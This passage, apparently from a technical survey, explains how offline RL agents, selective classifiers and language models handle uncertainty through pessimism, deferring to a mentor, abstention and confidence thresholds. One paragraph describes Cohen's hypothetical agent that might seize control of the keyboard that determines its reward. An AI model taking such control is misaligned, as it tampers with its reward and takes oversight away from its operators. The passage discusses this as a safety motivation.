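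The agent explores only if some networks in its ensemble predict that the second arm is better, and nothing in the recorded data ensures that any will. If all the networks had predicted a payoff of 0.3 for that arm, the agent would have had no reason to try it.

### Uncertainty as something to resolve

The idea of averaging over possible worlds in offline RL comes from *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022). A limited record is consistent with many environments that behave alike on the recorded actions but differ elsewhere. The paper treats deployment as if someone had placed the agent in one of these environments at random without telling it which. Each new observation makes some of the environments less likely, so the best action depends on what the agent has seen so far as well as on its current state. The paper calls this an epistemic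 POMDP, a partially observable decision problem in which the agent can't directly observe which environment it is in.

In one example, a driver's record covers the main roads well but a shorter side street poorly. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road. A policy that ignores uncertainty takes the side street and may get stuck there. An adaptive policy tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked.

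In another example, an agent is in a room with four doors, and a picture shows which one is unlocked. If the agent misreads the picture, it walks to a locked door. The failed attempt doesn't change its state, so a fixed policy keeps trying the same door until the episode ends. The agent needs to treat the failed attempt as evidence, so more pessimism wouldn't help.

Their method, APE-V, trains an ensemble of Q-networks and gives them equal weights at first. After every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(−error²), where the error is the gap between the network's value estimate and the value implied by what just happened. If two networks have errors of 2 and 0, their weights go from 50% each to about 2% and 98%. The policy receives the weights as an input and favors actions that the more accurate networks value highly.

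In a version of the door task with real photographs, the adaptive policy often succeeded even when only one network had classified the picture correctly. A policy based on the lower confidence bound did much worse as more networks were wrong, since each wrong network added to the penalty on the correct door. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V succeeded 31% of the time on unfamiliar ones, and its conservative counterpart 23%. With 1,000 training mazes, the success rates were closer, at 79% and 75%.

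APE-V's gains on D4RL's locomotion tasks were small. It scored 90.3 on medium walker data, compared with 87.9 for SAC-N, but scored lower than SAC-N on medium-replay hopper data. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely leave an agent with several distinct hypotheses to test.

### How NEUBAY uses uncertainty to end imagined runs

Ni and colleagues extended the slot-machine agent to robots in a method called NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), which trains 100 world models for the agent to practice in. Each imagined run uses one model throughout, whereas MOPO picks a model at random for every step. The agent can therefore use its experience during a run to work out which world it is in, with a recurrent network as its memory.

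Without a penalty, inflated Q-values become a problem again. NEUBAY limits them by making the imagined runs long. For a run of H steps, the training target is

target = discounted sum of H imagined rewards + γ^H × Q(final state, next action)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the final Q-value is 100 too high. The error adds about 95 to the target after a rollout of five steps, about 13 after 200 steps, and less than 1 after 500. With long rollouts, the target therefore depends mostly on the imagined rewards, which are accurate only if the world model is.

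A world model's errors can build up over a long imagined run, so NEUBAY ends the run when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. This cutoff doesn't penalize the agent, because the Q-network estimates the value of what would have followed instead of counting it as zero. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest imagined runs lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps.

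NEUBAY's average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5 under a stricter, seemingly more cautious limit, which ended runs at a level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded data exceeded. The shorter runs reduced errors from the world model but made the targets depend more on inflated Q-values.

### Where penalties still win

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, a similar collection with narrower data. It set a new best average score on seven of them, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. The best conservative methods still had higher averages in every group:

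| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Antmaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best method that uses a world model. MSG, an ensemble method without a world model, averaged about 84 on the antmazes.

The results across datasets partly match the slot machine example. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets with low-quality behavior, five of the seven with mediocre behavior and moderately broad coverage, and only three of the 15 narrow datasets.

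The effect of adding an uncertainty penalty back to NEUBAY depended on the task. A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, while the strongest cut it to 57.4. But on medium hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four antmazes where NEUBAY had any success, every penalty hurt performance, and even the smallest reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Each task that benefited needed a different penalty strength, and the researchers chose settings by running policies in the simulator.

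These scores also don't measure adaptation directly. Ni and colleagues removed the agent's memory, so it couldn't adapt during an episode, and retuned its mix of real and imagined data. Its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. Much of NEUBAY's performance on these robots therefore seems to come from training on long imagined runs. Memory was essential in the antmazes, where the average fell to 1.3 without it.

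Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that current benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves through interaction. They propose giving an agent several episodes in the same environment and reporting its return in each. They also warn that a very conservative policy can be hard to improve later, because it explores slowly from a narrow starting point during further training and may never try actions it has almost ruled out. They accept that some conservatism may still be needed and that designers could adjust it after training.

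### The survival instinct

Staying close to the data can have a benefit unrelated to estimating values correctly. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with the true rewards deliberately replaced by zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The scores below are for ATAC, an algorithm that builds pessimism into how it trains its Q-network.

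| Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper data, agents with wrong rewards did better than agents with the true reward. They also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 steps in the data.

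Pessimism gives the lowest value to leaving the recorded data, so the agent looks for behavior that will keep it within the data for a long time. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so in the medium hopper data the longest runs are also the best ones. An agent that only tries to stay within the data therefore learns not to fall. An imitator doesn't learn this, because it copies each recorded action even if that action leads to a fall several steps later.

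Li and colleagues proved that a pessimistic learner will do nearly as well as the best policy under any of a set of wrong rewards, given these main conditions:

- The data cover everything the best policy would do.
- The learner is pessimistic enough to avoid leaving the data.
- The data have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within them and does well under the wrong reward also does well under the true one.

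The last condition fails on the cheetah data in the table. Good and bad cheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favor the good ones. The condition also holds less well on the medium-replay hopper data, which came from many different policies, so there are many ways to stay within it.

The result applies to both approaches to caution, since the proof covers MOPO, which estimates uncertainty, as well as ATAC, which doesn't. But in practice, a pessimistic method can still fail when the reward is wrong. On medium walker data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. The agents also had some indirect help in the experiments, because the researchers chose the strength of pessimism for each dataset and reward by checking true scores in the simulator.

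The survival instinct may explain why a penalty helped NEUBAY so much on medium hopper data. On that dataset, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so a penalty for leaving the data also trains the robot to stay upright. This can't be the full explanation, because medium walker data have a similar bias and NEUBAY scored 106.4 there without a penalty, the best result in the comparison.

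### When familiar behavior is unsafe

The protection depends on what the data contains. In the wrong-reward tests, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker fell. If they had kept these steps, an agent could have fallen over and still stayed within the data.

ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of 16 navigation tasks when trained on data with every unsafe step removed. On the four tasks that involve moving in circles, it exceeded the limit by a factor of roughly three to six. Algorithms designed for safety also did poorly on those four, though they came much closer to the limit. Removing unsafe examples from the data therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid unsafe states.

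A record of past decisions can also be biased in ways its user doesn't want. If those decisions discriminated against some group, an agent that stays close to them will tend to repeat the discrimination. Li and colleagues warn that changing the rewards may not correct this, for the same reason that wrong rewards did so little harm on the hopper.

Familiar behavior can also become unsafe when the world changes. If a bridge closes after someone has recorded a driver's trips, the usual route becomes dangerous. A policy with no memory and a fixed penalty on other routes cannot respond to the first warning sign.

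### An agent that defers to a mentor

Exploration is risky when some mistakes are permanent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe.

The agent has a set of world models and a degree of belief in each one. It takes the most likely models until their combined belief exceeds a number β, and then picks the plan with the best worst-case value among those models. Here is an example with values between 0 and 1:

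| World model | Belief | Value of plan 1 | Value of plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 25% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 12% | 0 | 0.4 |

If β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and picks plan 1, whose worst value is 0.8. If β = 0.95, it also considers the third model. Plan 1 could now be worth 0, so the agent picks plan 2, whose worst value is 0.4.

Next, the agent decides whether to act or defer. It randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behavior according to its beliefs, then estimates what the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own best worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if the agent's best worst-case value is 0.4, the mentor's value is 0.7, and the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It always defers when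 its best worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

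The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before, such as an explosion. For any such event, one can construct a second model that matches the true world model until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the first explosion, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that immediately causes an explosion has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan or defers. This works even if nobody has told the agent that explosions are bad.

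The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model and c is its initial belief in the twin divided by w. Suppose w = 0.01 and c = 0.1. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to raise w to 0.5, β = 0.9995 is sufficient.

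The safety proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the agent can represent the twin. The performance results also require actual rewards to stay above zero, so that the agent's worst-case value forces it to defer only a finite number of times. In practice, the agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models. The guarantee doesn't prevent the mentor from causing the event, and once that has happened, even by mistake, the agent may cause it again.

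In a summary posted under the name michaelcohen, Cohen acknowledges that an agent pessimistic enough to be reliably safe might not be very useful, since more pessimism means more observation before it acts. But he expects that even a much less pessimistic agent would avoid some disasters. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If it believed only the keyboard mattered, it might seize control of it. A pessimistic agent that still thinks its reward might depend on the operators' satisfaction would expect this to displease them, so it would prefer to satisfy them.

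### Asking when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) guarantees high reward for a learner that can ask a mentor, even in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. In some earlier work on catastrophes, the agent was told in advance which actions to avoid. Guaranteeing high reward is also harder than only avoiding catastrophe, because an agent that does nothing useful may be perfectly safe.

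Vanessa Kosoy's earlier work (2019) showed that an agent can eventually earn the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The 2025 paper doesn't prove this, and its bound on lost reward grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. As a rough illustration, if an agent needs advice once for every interval of 0.1 in each dimension, it needs ten answers when one number between 0 and 1 describes the situation and a million when six such numbers do.

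The slot machine shows how an uncertainty estimate can help an agent choose between exploring and asking. Suppose the second arm is equally likely to pay at a rate of 0.2 or 0.8, so that testing it and committing earns 63 on average over 100 rounds. Now add a chance that the first pull of that arm breaks the machine and ends the game with nothing. A mentor knows whether the arm is safe and charges 1 for the answer. The expected totals are:

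| Chance that the arm breaks the machine | Stay with the first arm | Explore | Ask, then explore if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| 10% | 50 | 56.7 | 60.7 |
| 30% | 50 | 44.1 | 58.1 |
| 95% | 50 | 3.2 | 49.7 |

The agent should explore if the chance of disaster is below 2%, ask if it is between 2% and about 92%, and otherwise stay with the first arm. An agent with a large fixed penalty on the second arm always stays, even when the risk is tiny or asking would lose little reward. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate during training, as MOPO does, has the same result once the policy is fixed. An agent that can't ask and only averages over possible worlds will explore whenever the chance of disaster is below about 21%, which would be reckless at a power station.

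An agent doesn't always need to calculate its uncertainty while it runs in order to explore or ask for help. NEUBAY's recurrent policy explores because it was trained in many possible worlds, and a designer could similarly train an agent to ask by rewarding it for asking when it is uncertain. But an agent with an explicit estimate can change its decision without retraining when the mentor's price or the harm a disaster would cause changes.

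The estimate still has to be right about an action that may never have appeared in the data. If the agent believes the chance of breaking the machine is 1% when it is really 30%, it will explore, expecting to earn 62, but will earn 44 on average, which is less than it would have earned without considering the second arm.

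## Should a classifier be trained to reject inputs, or rejected when its confidence is low?

A classifier that can pass difficult inputs to a person has a simpler choice than an agent with a mentor, because its decision on one input doesn't affect the next. Usually, a filter treats the probability of the classifier's top class as an explicit estimate of confidence, and withholds the answer if that probability is below a threshold. The alternative is to train the network itself to reject inputs.

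### Thresholding the top class probability

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Softmax converts scores of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. A threshold of 80% accepts the top answer, and a threshold of 90% rejects it. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the more confident answers are more often right. Varying the threshold on a single trained network gives the whole risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

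*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) measured part of this curve on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network misclassified 6.79% of all images, but only 2.89% of the 90% it was most confident about and 1.05% of the top 80%. The paper also tested a confidence estimate that takes more computation, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. This did no better, with an error rate of 1.08% on its top 80%. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), simple confidence scores have repeatedly proved hard to beat in large comparisons of image classifiers, once the classifiers are well trained.

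The threshold still falls well short of a perfect selector, which withholds every wrong answer before any right one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with this ideal. If a classifier has accuracy a, a perfect selector makes no errors at any coverage up to a. At a higher coverage c, its error rate is 1 − a/c. The CIFAR-10 network was right 93.21% of the time, so at 95% coverage a perfect selector would have an error rate of 1 − 0.9321/0.95 = 1.9%, compared with the threshold's 4.55%.

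### SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers

SelectiveNet adds a second output to the network, called a selection head, which gives each input a score g between 0 and 1. The system answers if g exceeds 0.5. During training, g also determines how much each image counts toward the loss:

selective loss = (average of g × prediction loss) / (average g) + 32 × max(0, target coverage − average g)²

The first term rewards the network for giving low scores to images it would get wrong. Without the second term, the network could earn this reward by rejecting almost everything. If the target coverage is 80% and the average score g is 0.7, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32.

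A third output learns to classify every image, and its ordinary loss makes up half of the total. This keeps the network from concentrating on a few easy images before it has learned useful features. Only the first two outputs are used after training.

Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a separate network for each target coverage and got these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Coverage | Threshold on an ordinary network | SelectiveNet |
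|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

At 80% coverage, the difference is about 15 errors among 8,000 answered images. SelectiveNet also missed its coverage targets at first, answering 80% of test images when the target was 75%. An ordinary threshold chosen on the training images missed by more, answering only 64%, because networks tend to be more confident on the images they were trained on. Setting either threshold on separate images, which don't need labels, solves the problem.

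*Deep Gamblers* adds an "abstain" class instead of a selection head and treats classification as betting on a horse race. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve, which is the abstain class. If the correct class is y and the odds are o, training maximizes the average of

log(o × stake on y + reserve)

Suppose the odds are 2 and the top class has a true probability p above 50%. Setting the slope of the expected logarithm to zero gives a best stake of 2p − 1 on that class and a reserve of 2(1 − p):

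| Chance that the top class is right | Stake on it | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The reserve falls steadily as p rises, so a perfectly trained gambler would reject inputs in the same order as a threshold on a perfectly estimated p. If the abstain class does better in practice, it must be because of how real networks learn.

The selection score and the reserve are both numbers that a designer can compare with a threshold, so neither method is purely built-in pessimism. Unlike ordinary confidence, both numbers come from a training objective designed specifically for rejection.

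### Does the gain come from the selector or the classifier?

The SelectiveNet comparison doesn't settle whether a trained selector is better than a confidence threshold, because it tested them on different networks. SelectiveNet could have performed better because its selector detected errors more accurately, or because its training produced a better classifier.

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, separated the effect of training from the effect of the selector, the rule that decides which inputs to reject. They trained networks with a selection head or an abstain class, then discarded that part and thresholded the same network's class probabilities instead. Comparing the two selectors on one network isolates the selector's effect, while comparing the thresholded network with an ordinary thresholded classifier isolates the effect of training.

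On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the networks did better without their trained selectors when accepting the same share of inputs. On CIFAR-10, the differences were marginal. Feng and colleagues concluded that the methods' advantage came from training a classifier that generalizes better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found a similar pattern in language models.

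This weakens the case for trained rejection, but the training can still be useful. A developer can keep the better classifier it produces and drop the selector, which makes it possible to change coverage at any time again.

### Why better calibration rarely helps

At a fixed coverage, the selective risk depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. Suppose a system may answer two of four inputs, and its true chances of answering them correctly are 99%, 90%, 70% and 60%. Answering the best two gives an expected accuracy of 94.5%. If the confidence score instead ranks the 99% and 70% inputs highest, this error lowers the expected accuracy by ten percentage points, to 84.5%.

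Many calibration methods can't recover those points, because they change the probabilities but not how the inputs rank by confidence. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all class scores by a constant before applying softmax. It can change the ranking when there are more than two classes, but Rabanser and Papernot found that this rarely makes much difference. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap to the perfect selector nearly unchanged.

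Calibration matters when a designer sets the threshold in advance based on how harmful an error would be, as the p − τ rule requires. If a classifier reports 90% confidence on answers that are right 75% of the time, it will accept those answers at an 80% threshold when it should withhold them. Calibration corrects this by changing the coverage, but it doesn't change the risk at any given coverage.

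A score can improve the order only if it uses new information. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, an ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. Self-adaptive training, which uses an abstain class and softens the labels of doubtful training images, helped a little.

They checked for remaining ranking errors by training a small model to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this model clearly improved on the ordinary network's own confidence, so the network's features contained information about its mistakes that was not reflected in its confidence. The model added little for the ensemble or the self-adaptive network. On photographs of car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement.

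Some of the gap is unavoidable. If two people would label the same blurred image differently, no selector can reliably predict which label the test will count as correct. A network too small for the task also makes errors that it detects poorly. Rabanser and Papernot derive an upper bound on the gap from these sources plus ranking errors, limited test data, imperfect training and changes in the data. The sources interact, so the bound doesn't show exactly how much each contributes.

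### When unfamiliar inputs raise confidence

The test images discussed so far resembled the training images. Two well-known results about unfamiliar images seem to contradict each other. Kang and colleagues found that outputs drift toward a constant best guess, while Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence can approach 100%.

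The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a straight-line function within each. If we multiply an image's pixel values by ever larger numbers, the input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, and the score that rises fastest exceeds the others by a growing margin.

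Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.2 times the scaling factor:

| Scaling factor | Gap between scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% |
| 50 | 10 | 99.995% |

Temperature scaling only delays the rise, because it divides the gap by a constant. The theorem holds for almost every starting input if no two classes have the same slopes in the outer region, a condition that trained networks should nearly always meet. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) similarly proves that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach straight-line functions along any direction from the origin.

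Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how far the effect reaches by scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. When they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of these images, so the limited range offers no reliable protection.

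### Reconciling the two results

The two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. In a ReLU network, the strength of the signal reaching the output depends on the input's size and on how well the input matches the patterns in the network's weights. Kang and colleagues studied inputs of ordinary size that match those patterns poorly, such as noisy photographs or sketches, and their theory explicitly limits the input's size. Hein and colleagues kept the input's direction fixed and let its size grow without limit. If a poor match reduces the signal to a tenth of its usual strength, making the input ten times as large can restore it.

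Hein's measurements on ordinary images partly agree with Kang's. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 94.9% on its own test images to between 74% and 80% on four other image collections. But if its predictions had drifted all the way to the constant guess, its confidence would have fallen to about 10%, because there are ten classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted between 67% and 78% of the unfamiliar ones.

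The drift also doesn't protect against a deliberate search for inputs that get high confidence. When Hein and colleagues slightly adjusted noise images to raise the classifier's confidence, its average confidence reached 100% on all four datasets they tried.

### Using the drift to obtain caution

Kang and colleagues tested their reward-predicting classifier on four image datasets, with a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier that always named its top class earned about the same reward on familiar images but fell further and further behind on less familiar ones. The reward predictor stayed much closer to an upper bound, obtained by using a confidence threshold calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves.

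The experiment shows that a safe default can produce useful caution without a separate uncertainty estimate. Kang and colleagues didn't test a threshold set without access to the shifted images, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting rewards is better than thresholding. The drift should help such a threshold too, because with ten equally common classes it pulls the top probability toward 10%, well below the 80% that these rewards require.

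Both methods can fail when one class dominates the training data. If 95% of a screening program's training images show healthy patients, the constant guess is "healthy" with 95% confidence, which passes an 80% threshold. A reward predictor would also answer, because it would predict a reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75 for "healthy" and 0 for abstaining. Either method could therefore confidently classify an image from a broken scanner as healthy.

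### Outlier Exposure: training for flat predictions

A developer can also train the network to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second set of images that belong to none of the classes. Their training objective for images is

loss = ordinary loss on labeled images + 0.5 × cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the predictions on outliers

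With ten classes, the cross-entropy is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives each class 10%, and it rises to 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. After training, a threshold on the top probability rejects inputs as before, so Outlier Exposure combines a pessimistic training objective with an explicit uncertainty estimate at run time. Because its target is equal probabilities rather than the classes' shares of the data, it could also correct the unsafe default in the screening example.

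Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether this worked on kinds of outliers that the network had not seen in training. They set each threshold to catch a fixed share of the outliers and counted how many normal inputs it rejected by mistake:

| Classifier's normal data | Outliers caught | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
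| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 95% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | 90% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Movie reviews | 90% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The method gave the same protection with fewer false alarms, which are a form of over-caution. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the outlier term so that it had a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy.

How well a classifier detects new kinds of outliers depends on which outliers it was trained on. A classifier of house numbers learned to detect emojis and street-sign letters after training with general photographs as outliers. Training with noise-distorted images instead gave no improvement on new outliers, because the network memorized what the noise looked like.

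Hein and colleagues trained for flat predictions on smoothed noise instead. In a stronger version, they searched around each noise image for the most confidently classified variation and trained on that. The average confidence of their CIFAR-10 classifiers was:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
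| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Training on plain noise prevented high confidence on plain noise but barely helped with noise that someone had altered. The stronger version of the training also worked on altered noise, but neither version made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's. Built-in caution of this kind depends on which unfamiliar inputs the developer thought to include in training. Even the stronger version could not prevent high confidence on inputs scaled up far enough, because it didn't change the network's structure.

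### Confidence under distribution shift

Classifiers in use often receive inputs from familiar classes under new conditions, such as worse weather or a different camera. They should still classify many of these inputs, so rejecting everything unusual would be over-cautious. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to this case, reporting that uncertainty estimates get worse as the data change. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find this problem.

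Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including blur and fog, and tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap between selecting by a confidence threshold and selecting perfectly widened as the damage became more severe.

Part of that widening comes from lower accuracy alone. Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate and a selector withholds half of its answers at random. About 7% of the remaining answers will be wrong, whereas a perfect selector would leave no errors. If accuracy falls to 60%, the gap between the two selectors grows from 7 to 40 points, even though the random selector is no worse at selecting. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that confidence has become less informative.

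*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides more direct evidence from large pretrained models for satellite images. It measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves when the 10% with the lowest confidence are withheld. The improvement shrank to zero as the images became more degraded, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Withholding 100 answers, 60 of them right, leaves accuracy on the rest at 60%. If 70 of the withheld answers are right, accuracy falls to 530/900, or 58.9%, because the filter removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

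This can happen even when a model drifts toward a constant guess. The drift can lower confidence on all the shifted images, so that a fixed threshold rejects more of them, without making the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the satellite tests, the models also stayed confident in their wrong answers, so their confidence couldn't even be used to detect that the images had changed.

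Training a selector may not help when new inputs differ from the training data (distribution shift), because the selector learns from that data too. Statistical guarantees have the same limit. In earlier work, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs, below a target with high probability, but only for new inputs from the same source as the images used to set the threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes selective classification under distribution shift as critical yet underexplored.

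Rabanser and Papernot recommend adding a separate check for shift. One option is to compare a batch of new inputs with the training data, as Kang and colleagues did to measure unfamiliarity. Such a check can warn an operator that the classifier's confidence may no longer be reliable. It can't identify which new answers are wrong, so the operator may have to label some of the new images before trusting any threshold on them.

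## Should a language model learn to say "I don't know", or have its answers filtered?

A language model can abstain by saying "I don't know". Developers can train it to do this (abstention training), or they can let it answer every question and withhold the low-confidence answers (selective answering). Confidence is harder to estimate for a language model than for a classifier, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

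### Training a model to abstain

A model trained only on correct answers never sees an example of abstaining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, added such examples in two steps:

1. Ask the model each training question once and compare its answer with the reference answer.
2. Write "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong, then train the model on the result.

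The trained model still answers when it is unsure, and "I am unsure" counts as an abstention. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

These labels come from an estimate of what the model knows, so R-Tuning combines built-in pessimism with an explicit uncertainty estimate. The estimate is crude, because a model can be right once by luck. Another version, R-Tuning-U, asks each question ten times and measures how much the answers vary:

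entropy = −(sum over distinct answers of share × ln share)

Entropy is 0 for ten identical answers, 0.69 for an even split between two answers, and 2.30 for ten different answers. The half of the questions with the highest entropy gets the label "I am unsure". This version needs no reference answers, but it marks half of the questions as uncertain however much the model knows.

A strict confidence threshold can leave a model with few training examples of answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) trained models to follow a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the training target was an answer for only 3.3% of OLMo 3 7B's questions, compared with 29.0% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

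The R-Tuning paper reports that learning uncertainty during training worked better than filtering answers afterward. In all 12 combinations of model and test, R-Tuning-U scored higher than a filter that measured agreement among ten answers. The score was average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy of the top-ranked answers over many cutoffs. Because this score also rises when a model gets more questions right, the comparison doesn't show that R-Tuning-U was better at detecting errors. When the researchers used R-Tuning-U's confidence to rank the ordinary model's answers, it did worse than agreement in 10 of the 12 combinations.

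### TruthRL's three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models to abstain without calculating any uncertainty. The model writes several responses to each question, and another language model grades them. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. Training makes responses more likely if they scored above the average for that question and less likely if below. These rewards correspond to τ = 0.5 in the threshold rule, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%.

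TruthRL gives a correct answer a reward of +1, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer −1. Suppose the model writes one wrong answer and one "I don't know" to the same question. The group's average reward is −0.5, so training makes abstaining more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If both responses earned −1, training would favor neither. If the group instead contains two correct answers and one abstention, the average is 0.67 and abstaining becomes less likely. The model can thus learn to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone marking those questions in advance.

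Wei and colleagues also tried adding an estimate of what the model knew. They labeled a question as unknown if the model had failed it in all 256 attempts before training, and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on it. On average over four benchmarks, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed during training.

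They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and let it read retrieved documents. The results on CRAG's test questions were:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reward of +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

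A model trained with TruthRL made half as many errors as one trained for accuracy alone, but it also gave fewer correct answers. A filter could give the accuracy-trained model the same results by withholding 23.8% of its answers, provided that about 84% of the withheld answers were wrong.

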